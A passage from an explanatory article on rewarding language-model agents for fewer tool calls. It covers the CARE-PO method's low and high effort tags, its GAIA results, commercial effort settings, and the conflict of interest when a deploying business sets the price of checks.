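The second question is left to a tag in the prompt, which changes γ. The low tag asks the model to prefer fewer calls and sets γ to 1.5. The high tag allows extra calls for checking or for missing evidence, and sets γ to 1/1.5 = 0.67. Near the budget, one more call thus costs 2.25 times as much under the low tag as under the high one. With a budget of four calls, right answers earn these rewards:

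| Attempt | Low tag | High tag |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls, all facts found | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| Four calls, all facts found | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight calls, all facts found | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| No calls, no facts found | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row departs from the report's original ranking. A right answer without a call earns less than a right answer reached by finding all the evidence in two calls, so tc can beat nc. This makes sense for research tasks that need several calls, where a right answer without any is probably a guess. It would be a poor reward for simple factual questions, such as the date of the Suez Canal, that a model can answer from memory.

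As with the gated rewards, the model can still trade accuracy for fewer calls even though failures score below successes. Suppose it finds all the facts in two calls and would be right 70% of the time if it stopped there, while two more calls to check them would raise that to 90%. Ignoring partial credit for wrong answers, which doesn't change the outcome, stopping early earns 0.7 × 1.32 = 0.92 under the low tag and checking earns 0.90. Under the high tag, stopping earns 0.81 and checking still earns 0.90. The model should skip the checks under the low tag and make them under the high tag, as intended.

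During training, each rollout has a 40% chance of getting the low tag, a 40% chance of the high tag and a 20% chance of neither. Every group of eight rollouts also includes the original successful attempt. If all eight fail, that attempt raises the average, so failures without a call get a negative advantage. CARE-PO's call counts stayed well above zero at all three model sizes, including the size at which OTC collapsed.

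Here are the results on GAIA, averaged over three runs, with calls per question in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Low tag | High tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27.5% (8.27) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 40.2% (8.26) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 51.3% (10.66) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

Across both tags, the trained model is more accurate and makes fewer calls than the untrained model in five of six cases, and in the sixth accuracy is practically unchanged. Much of the improvement comes from reducing the number of attempts that keep making calls without progress. At 9B, the share of attempts that hit the limit of 20 calls fell from 15.6% to 1.4% under the low tag, which accounts for over half of the reduction in calls. Almost all of those attempts had ended in wrong answers, so cutting them short lost very few correct ones.

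The tags worked less well as a choice for the user. Only the 9B model offered a real trade-off, where the high tag added four points of accuracy for about one extra call per question. That tag makes sense for a user who would accept 25 extra calls to get one more correct answer. At 4B, the high tag added 2.6 calls and no accuracy. At 27B, the low tag used fewer calls and was 2.7 points more accurate. That gap is only four or five of GAIA's 165 questions, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that more calls helped.

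The 9B model also lost accuracy under both tags on the other four question sets that Ye and colleagues tried. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with the high tag and 63.2% with the low one. As with OTC, the model made few unnecessary calls on questions that link two facts. A user who wanted the original accuracy would have had to go back to the original model. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses.

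Training gives the tags some of their effect. When Ye and colleagues added them to the untrained 9B model's prompt, the low tag reduced calls by only 1.25 and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. When they trained the model with the same γ for both tags, it made more calls under the high tag than with the full method but answered only 40.6% of questions correctly, compared with 43.8%.

Even the summary score for these results includes a price per call. Ye and colleagues score a single operating point by its hypervolume, accuracy × (1 − calls / 20). The untrained 9B model scores 0.236, so a model that never called a tool and answered 24% of the questions correctly would beat it with 0.24. Ye and colleagues calculate that, at the low-tag result for 9B, saving one call raises the score as much as gaining about 2.4 points of accuracy. They therefore base their main conclusions on accuracy and calls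 separately.

### Effort settings in commercial models

Developers of leading models now offer something similar. FutureSearch lists a "reasoning.effort" setting for OpenAI's models and a "thinking_level" setting for Google's Gemini models that control how deeply a model reasons.

Anthropic says in its developer documentation that the effort setting for its Claude models affects every token the model writes, including tool calls and their inputs, and that lower effort means "fewer and terser tool calls". The default is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high for other models. Developers who leave the setting out get the default, so Anthropic sets the price of a call for them.

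In a tutorial for users, Anthropic explains that at higher effort Claude thinks longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work. Anthropic adds that Claude still fits its work to the problem, and effort shifts the baseline up or down. This is close to CARE-PO's division between what a task needs and what a user will pay.

But the effort setting raises or lowers reasoning and tool calls together, and some users might want more of one and less of the other. A hospital with a slow records system might want long reasoning and few look-ups, while a newsroom might want many searches and a quick answer.

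Users also can't tell from a word like "low" how much accuracy they will lose. In its guidance for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic advised developers to move down to medium or low only after confirming on their own tests that quality held up. The CARE-PO results support that advice, since a tag's effect on accuracy varied with model size and the kind of question. Following the advice requires a test set, which a company may have but someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day won't.

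### When one person pays and another is harmed

Letting whoever runs the model set the price works best if they also suffer from its errors, but often they don't. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and looking up a drug interaction raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 95%. If a right answer is worth 1 to the customer, the look-up is worth 0.15. It costs the pharmacy 0.02, so the benefit is more than seven times the cost. But if the pharmacy bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong answer, its own benefit is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, less than the cost. The pharmacy therefore saves money by choosing low effort, while the customer bears most of the risk.

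Conversely, a user with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing for one more search and might choose the highest effort for everything, even a simple question like the date of the Suez Canal. Usage limits give that user some reason to choose lower effort, and Anthropic warns in its tutorial that effort affects how quickly people reach their limits.

A price fixed in training is harder to notice than either. The answer "1869" looks the same whether the model was certain or skipped a search because training had penalized searches. Even the developer may not know the price, since GRPO can make it far higher than λ. An effort setting at least lets the person who controls it run the same questions at two levels and compare the results.

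The pharmacy's customer can't do that. A price the pharmacy set this morning is as hidden from the customer as one the developer set in training. The developer could fix a minimum for such questions and let the pharmacy set the price only above it. The pharmacy could also show customers whether the chatbot looked up the interaction, and let them ask for a check.
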